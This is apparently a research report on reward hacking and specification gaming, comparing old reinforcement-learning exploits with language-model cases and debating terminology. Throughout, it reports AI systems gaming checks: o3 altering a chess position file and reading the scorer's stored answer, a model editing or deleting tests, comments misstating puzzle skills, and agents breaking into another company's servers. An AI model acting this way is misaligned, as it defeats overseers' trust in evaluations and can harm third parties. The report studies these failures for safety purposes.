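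Common sense can make a search better at finding loopholes. People had some reason to hope that language models would instead break the pattern, because the early programs lacked the common sense to see why a behaviour was unwelcome. In one anecdote, researchers used a language model's judgement of what looks like progress to reward a program for playing NetHack, an old dungeon game. The program had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It was recorded as succeeding in 40 percent of attempts, which no earlier method had managed, but it had never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so monsters kept changing their appearance until one next to it looked like the Oracle, and the code that checked for success counted this as reaching the real one.

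If the failures form a continuum, there should also be cases in between, and FunSearch is a good example. In this Google DeepMind system, a language model writes variants of a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch made real progress on the mathematical problem of finding the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. It also found where the computer's memory held a correct answer and altered that memory to make the answer easier to match. METR saw o3 do something very similar when its code searched a running program for the scorer's stored answer. FunSearch falls between GenProg, which made random changes and kept what passed, and o3, which wrote its exploit within a single session. In FunSearch, a language model proposes the code and a score selects it, and it is hard to say at what point knowledge of the task enters.

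Another anecdote looks more like lying. In a system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles that were supposed to need particular skills, and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle needed. In one run, the first model began adding comments that said a puzzle needed, for example, tree traversal, when the code was simple and had nothing to do with trees. The second model then labelled the puzzles with the skills named in the comments. The first model needn't have intended to deceive, because its instructions named the skills it should use, and its comments may only have repeated them. The researchers fixed the problem by removing the comments before the second model saw the code, which would have worked whether or not the first model intended to deceive.

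The strongest version of the continuum view is that in every case a system succeeds on a proxy but fails at the intended goal, that selection by score can produce all of these cases, and that the cases between the extremes leave no obvious place to draw a line.

The collection is less helpful at the disputed end of the range. It mostly leaves out staged tests of manipulation and similar behaviour, and none of its 26 anecdotes is about a model that edits tests or tampers with a chess game. It also supports the distinction that critics draw between language models and earlier programs. It notes that some other NetHack programs, which killed monsters near the entrance for points instead of pursuing the game's goal, "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". It concludes that language models, however, bring a sophisticated understanding of norms and expectations, which optimisation then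 exploits. That understanding is new, even if the outcome is familiar.

### The boat race again, with language models

Giving old and new systems the same task is a more direct way to compare them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the "AI Safety Gridworlds" of 2017 into text that a language model can read. Some of these environments have both an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted.

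One of them, Boat Race, is a much simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction around a circuit, and the hidden score reflects its progress around the circuit. The agent can earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile instead of completing laps.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four existing models without further training. The prompts showed the grid, the model's own symbol, the four possible moves and a short history, but did not state a goal or a reward. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward.

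| Model in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| The same model, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | −24.2 | −23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B after training | about 22 | near 0 |

The trained models in the last row repeated the boat program's exploit. They stepped back and forth on one tile, making no progress, and earned nearly as much as a model that raced. Nobody had told them what the race was for, so they had hardly more information about the designer's intent than the boat program had. This is good evidence for one continuum, and it shows that unaware exploitation also occurs in newer kinds of program.

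The results for the untrained models are weaker evidence, although Çağatan and Zhao describe them as specification gaming too. GPT-5-mini fell into the two-tile loop and kept going after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. But it scored lower than Qwen3-235B-Thinking on both measures, so the loop wasn't an effective exploit. Qwen3-235B-Instruct also did badly on both measures, but improved on both once the researchers told it to complete laps, so its low scores seem to have come partly from misunderstanding the task rather than from gaming it.

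The scores also reveal little about causes in another environment, Absent Supervisor. A shortcut there crosses a tile that carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, and a safe agent avoids the tile either way. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, whereas a model taking advantage of the supervisor's absence would have gone the long way round when watched. Yet GPT-5-mini's scores, 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, look like those of an agent that misbehaves when nobody is watching.

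In Safe Interruptibility, a tile on the route may shut the agent down, and a safe agent doesn't try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score of 41.3 even though it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked straight into the tile and concluded after the shutdown that the object "must have been picked up".

Çağatan and Zhao think the trained models failed because they were competent from the start. The models headed for the nearest reward and never tried the better route, despite finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a standard method for making behaviour more varied. That explanation suits a model that doesn't discover the intended behaviour, but not Claude Opus 5, which described the intended behaviour in CheatBench and then opened the answer file.

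### Similar results from different causes

Critics of the continuum view argue that two systems can earn the same score in the same unwanted way, but for different reasons that call for different responses. Similarly, faulty wiring and arson can both burn down a house, and firefighters can treat both fires in the same way, but an electrician can prevent only the fire caused by wiring.

Writers on Goodhart's law had already divided it by cause. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complained in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people discussed these failures in ambiguous terms that hid how they differ. They described a "regulator" who has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it, and distinguished four ways optimisation can break the link between the two.

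| Variant | What breaks the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck or error | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Selection reaches conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds | Relying on a wind gauge in winds stronger than its design allows |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the relationship | A teacher who raises pupils' marks to improve their learning |
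| Adversarial | An agent with different goals breaks it | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the problems of agents that are part of the world they act in.

The regressional variant needs no agent except the person choosing. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus random error. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero, with variances σ_G² and σ_e², the expected value of an option with score M is:

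E[G | M] = M · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

With equal variances, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. The higher the score, the larger the expected shortfall, although a higher-scoring option is still the better choice. This shortfall arises without any exploitation. In the adversarial variant, someone else is also acting on the proxy and may respond to what the regulator does.

This appears to support a sharp division between proxies that fail under optimisation and proxies that an agent works against, but that division doesn't match the one between unaware and knowing exploitation. Manheim and Garrabrant split the adversarial variant into two. In "adversarial misalignment", an agent acts knowing how the regulator will use the measure. The agent must understand the measure, but it need not represent that the regulator would object. In a "cobra effect", the regulator offers an incentive,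 and the agent finds another way to raise the measure. That definition doesn't mention knowledge. The cobra breeders presumably knew what the bounty was for, but one could also describe the boat program as responding to a badly chosen incentive.

The categories also depend on the people involved. Changing the marks is a causal failure if the teacher is the regulator, but an adversarial one if a school judges the teacher by those marks. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the variants often occur together. This fits the Hugging Face attack, where impossible exercises pushed agents into unusual conditions and the agents also worked against the scorer.

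In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) extended the scheme to several interacting systems. He writes that agents can "stumble into or intentionally exploit" these failures, and his definition allows for malice without requiring it. His example of deliberate exploitation is Enron, an energy company that legally manipulated electricity prices by planning when power lines or plants would be out of service. So even a writer who separates causes carefully can find a use for a category that includes both accidents and deliberate exploitation.

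A difference in cause matters most if it changes what one can predict. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted curves to overoptimisation and warned that the curves might break down once models were capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy "actively manipulates the proxy". Such a breakdown would be strong evidence for separate kinds of failure, because a formula that describes one would fail for the other. They judged their own models too weak to manipulate the proxy, so their experiments couldn't test the warning.

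Anthropic's training experiments provide better evidence. Models learned different things from the same exploits depending on whether the prompt permitted the exploits, although this result may have a simpler explanation.

### Do intermediate cases settle it?

The cases between the boat program and the Hugging Face agents are probably too closely spaced for a boundary, as a defender of the continuum can reply, but that doesn't make the two ends alike. No exact minute separates day from night, yet people still need headlights after dark and not at noon. The series from GenProg through FunSearch to o3 shows only that some cases will be hard to classify.

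Gradual change can also have abrupt results. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as a sharp change in behaviour as people scale a system up, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary error. A wind gauge may work well up to its maximum speed and give systematically wrong readings beyond it. Similarly, a model might become a little more persistent with each round of training, with no visible effect until it runs out of honest methods and starts to look for the answer file.

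A difference in statistics alone can produce a different kind of failure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, particularly on how likely very large gaps are. When the distribution of gaps has a long tail, so that very large ones are rare but not negligible, optimising the measure can do harm.

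Both results are evidence against the idea that problems must increase smoothly as ability does. However, neither concerns what a system understands. A developer could accept that optimisation has thresholds and still think that a model's knowledge of the rules doesn't affect where they are.

### One dimension or several?

The word "continuum" suggests a single scale, with the boat program at one end and the Hugging Face agents at the other. We can check this by applying the four questions from the start of the report to five cases: the boat program, the chess game that Palisade Research gave o3, the edited scikit-learn test, the Anthropic model that learned to hack its training environments despite a warning not to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

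| Case | What did it exploit? | Where did the objective stand? | What did it represent of the intent? | Had anyone forbidden it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat program | A score that pays for targets | In a training reward | Nothing, so far as anyone can tell | No |
| Anthropic's warned model | Loopholes in programming exercises | In a training reward, as well as a prompt | It had the warning as text | Yes |
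| o3 at chess | A file that held the position | In a prompt | Enough to cheat less often when asked not to | No |
| Edited scikit-learn test | Its ability to change the test | In a prompt | It had the instructions as text | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | Weak isolation and another company's servers | In a prompt | Many agents wrote that their actions were unintended | Yes |

Consider only whether a training reward was at work and whether anyone had forbidden the act. Two yes-or-no questions allow four combinations. If the cases lay along one line, and each question divided that line at a single point, the two points would cut it into three stretches. At most three combinations could then occur, but the table contains all four:

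- a training reward and no ban, for the boat program
- a training reward and a ban, for Anthropic's warned model
- no training reward and no ban, for o3 at chess
- no training reward and a ban, for the edited test and the Hugging Face attack

These cases therefore can't be put in a single order that fits both questions. Whether o3 at chess is further from the boat program than Anthropic's warned model is depends on which question we use to compare them.

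A ban and a representation of what people want also seem able to occur independently of each other. The boat program had neither, and many of the Hugging Face agents had both. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, though no instruction had mentioned them. The last combination, a ban that the model has lost track of, is less certain, because METR could only suggest it as a possible explanation for some exploits.

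Someone could still call this a continuum in several dimensions, and some of the answers come in degrees. A model may never consider the rules, wonder about them, or state them outright, and a ban can be vague, as "don't cheat" is. But with several dimensions, "further along" no longer has a single meaning. Rogero's progression from simple exploits to coordinated attacks looks like a single line because his later examples tend to combine more planning, more awareness and more serious consequences. A forbidden exploit that a model openly explains, such as the edited test, doesn't fit neatly on that line.

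The four questions also leave out whom the system affected and whether it disclosed what it did, both of which matter to most people.

### Trying out the alternatives

Several people have proposed replacing the old terms, at least for language models. Manheim's 2019 paper already listed seven names for this family of failures, including "faulty reward functions", "strategic behavior" and "proxyeconomics", so a new name needs to mark a distinction that the existing ones don't. The table applies five candidate terms to the same five cases.

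| Term | Boat program | Warned model | o3 at chess | Edited test | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task gaming | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as regards the test |
| Cheating | Only if understanding doesn't matter | Yes | Yes, by the custom of chess | Yes | Yes, as regards the test |
| Eval hacking | Yes, as an accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loophole-finding | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
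| Deceptive instruction following | No | Only if it hid the hack | Only if it hid the tampering | No | Only towards the scorer |

Azarbal's term "task gaming" requires only that somebody set a task in a prompt, so outsiders can apply it without knowing how a model was trained. But it also groups o3's behavior in chess, where nobody had banned anything, with two cases of open disobedience.

"Cheating" is the easiest term for a general reader. It presumes a rule or shared custom that a system can violate, but it doesn't distinguish a written ban from a custom. It also sounds like an accusation, even when a writer uses it in NIST's neutral sense. The term suits the chess case well, because everybody knows that rearranging the board is not how one wins, but it suits CheatBench's jigsaw task less well, because the checker rejected the true answer.

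"Eval hacking" is the most ambitious proposal. It covers anything that makes the result of an evaluation unfaithful, and it sorts cases by whether they arise in training or afterwards and whether they are strategic or accidental. Using two distinctions is an improvement on a single scale. The term also covers developers deliberately training a model on the test questions, which the other four leave out.

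The proposal's weakness is its definition of "strategic", which requires a model to recognise that somebody is evaluating it and to reason about that. But a model can recognise a test without exploiting anything. *AI Finds A Way* describes a trial in which Anthropic researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence, answered the question about it, and remarked that someone might have put it there to test its attention. The proposal allows for this by treating awareness of a test as necessary but not sufficient for strategic hacking.

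The opposite case is harder to classify. Harry's model deleted his tests after he had told it not to cheat, and it may have done so knowingly but without any thought of an evaluation. Harry wasn't running one, so either "eval hacking" doesn't apply or his request has to count as an evaluation. The scheme also limits "task gaming" to strategic cases, whereas Azarbal uses it whatever the cause, so this replacement term already has two meanings.

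Steven Byrnes objected to calling such behaviour reward hacking and offered "loophole-finding" as one substitute. Unlike "cheating" and "task gaming", this term separates systems that stay within the stated rules from systems that break them. It fits the Lego arm and o3 at chess well, but not the edited test. However, "finding" can suggest a deliberate search, and in Bridgers and colleagues' psychological account, a person who exploits a loophole has understood the request. The term may therefore imply more understanding than the boat program had.

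Byrnes also offered a much longer phrase, that a model is generalising from training that rewarded cheating and loophole-finding. He pointed out that this is a hypothesis, which might be false, and that writers should state it openly instead of hinting at it. The phrase is too long for a headline, but it is the only one of these expressions from which readers can tell what evidence to ask for.

Kei, who had defended the broad usage against Byrnes, tentatively suggested "deceptive instruction following" for a model that regularly appears to do what users ask while secretly doing something else. Kei noted that the term ascribes intentions to the model. It would suit a model that claims to have solved an Olympiad problem when it knows it hasn't, but it fits the five cases badly. In the edited test case, the model disobeyed and said so in a comment, so it was neither deceptive nor following instructions.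 The Hugging Face agents did try to deceive, but they targeted an automated scorer rather than a user, and they had abandoned their instructions by then.

Each of the five terms either presumes that the system represented the act as unwanted or leaves this open, and none indicates whether a third party was involved. A short, plain sentence can cover both points, provided there is evidence for each part: "Agents told to use one specified flaw broke into another company's servers, and many wrote that this was not what the test intended."

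Sentences like that are hard to count, so surveys and incident databases still need short labels. They could use one broad label and record the answers to the four questions separately, as the AI Incident Database does with its separate field for intent. A researcher who doesn't know what a model represented could then leave that field blank.
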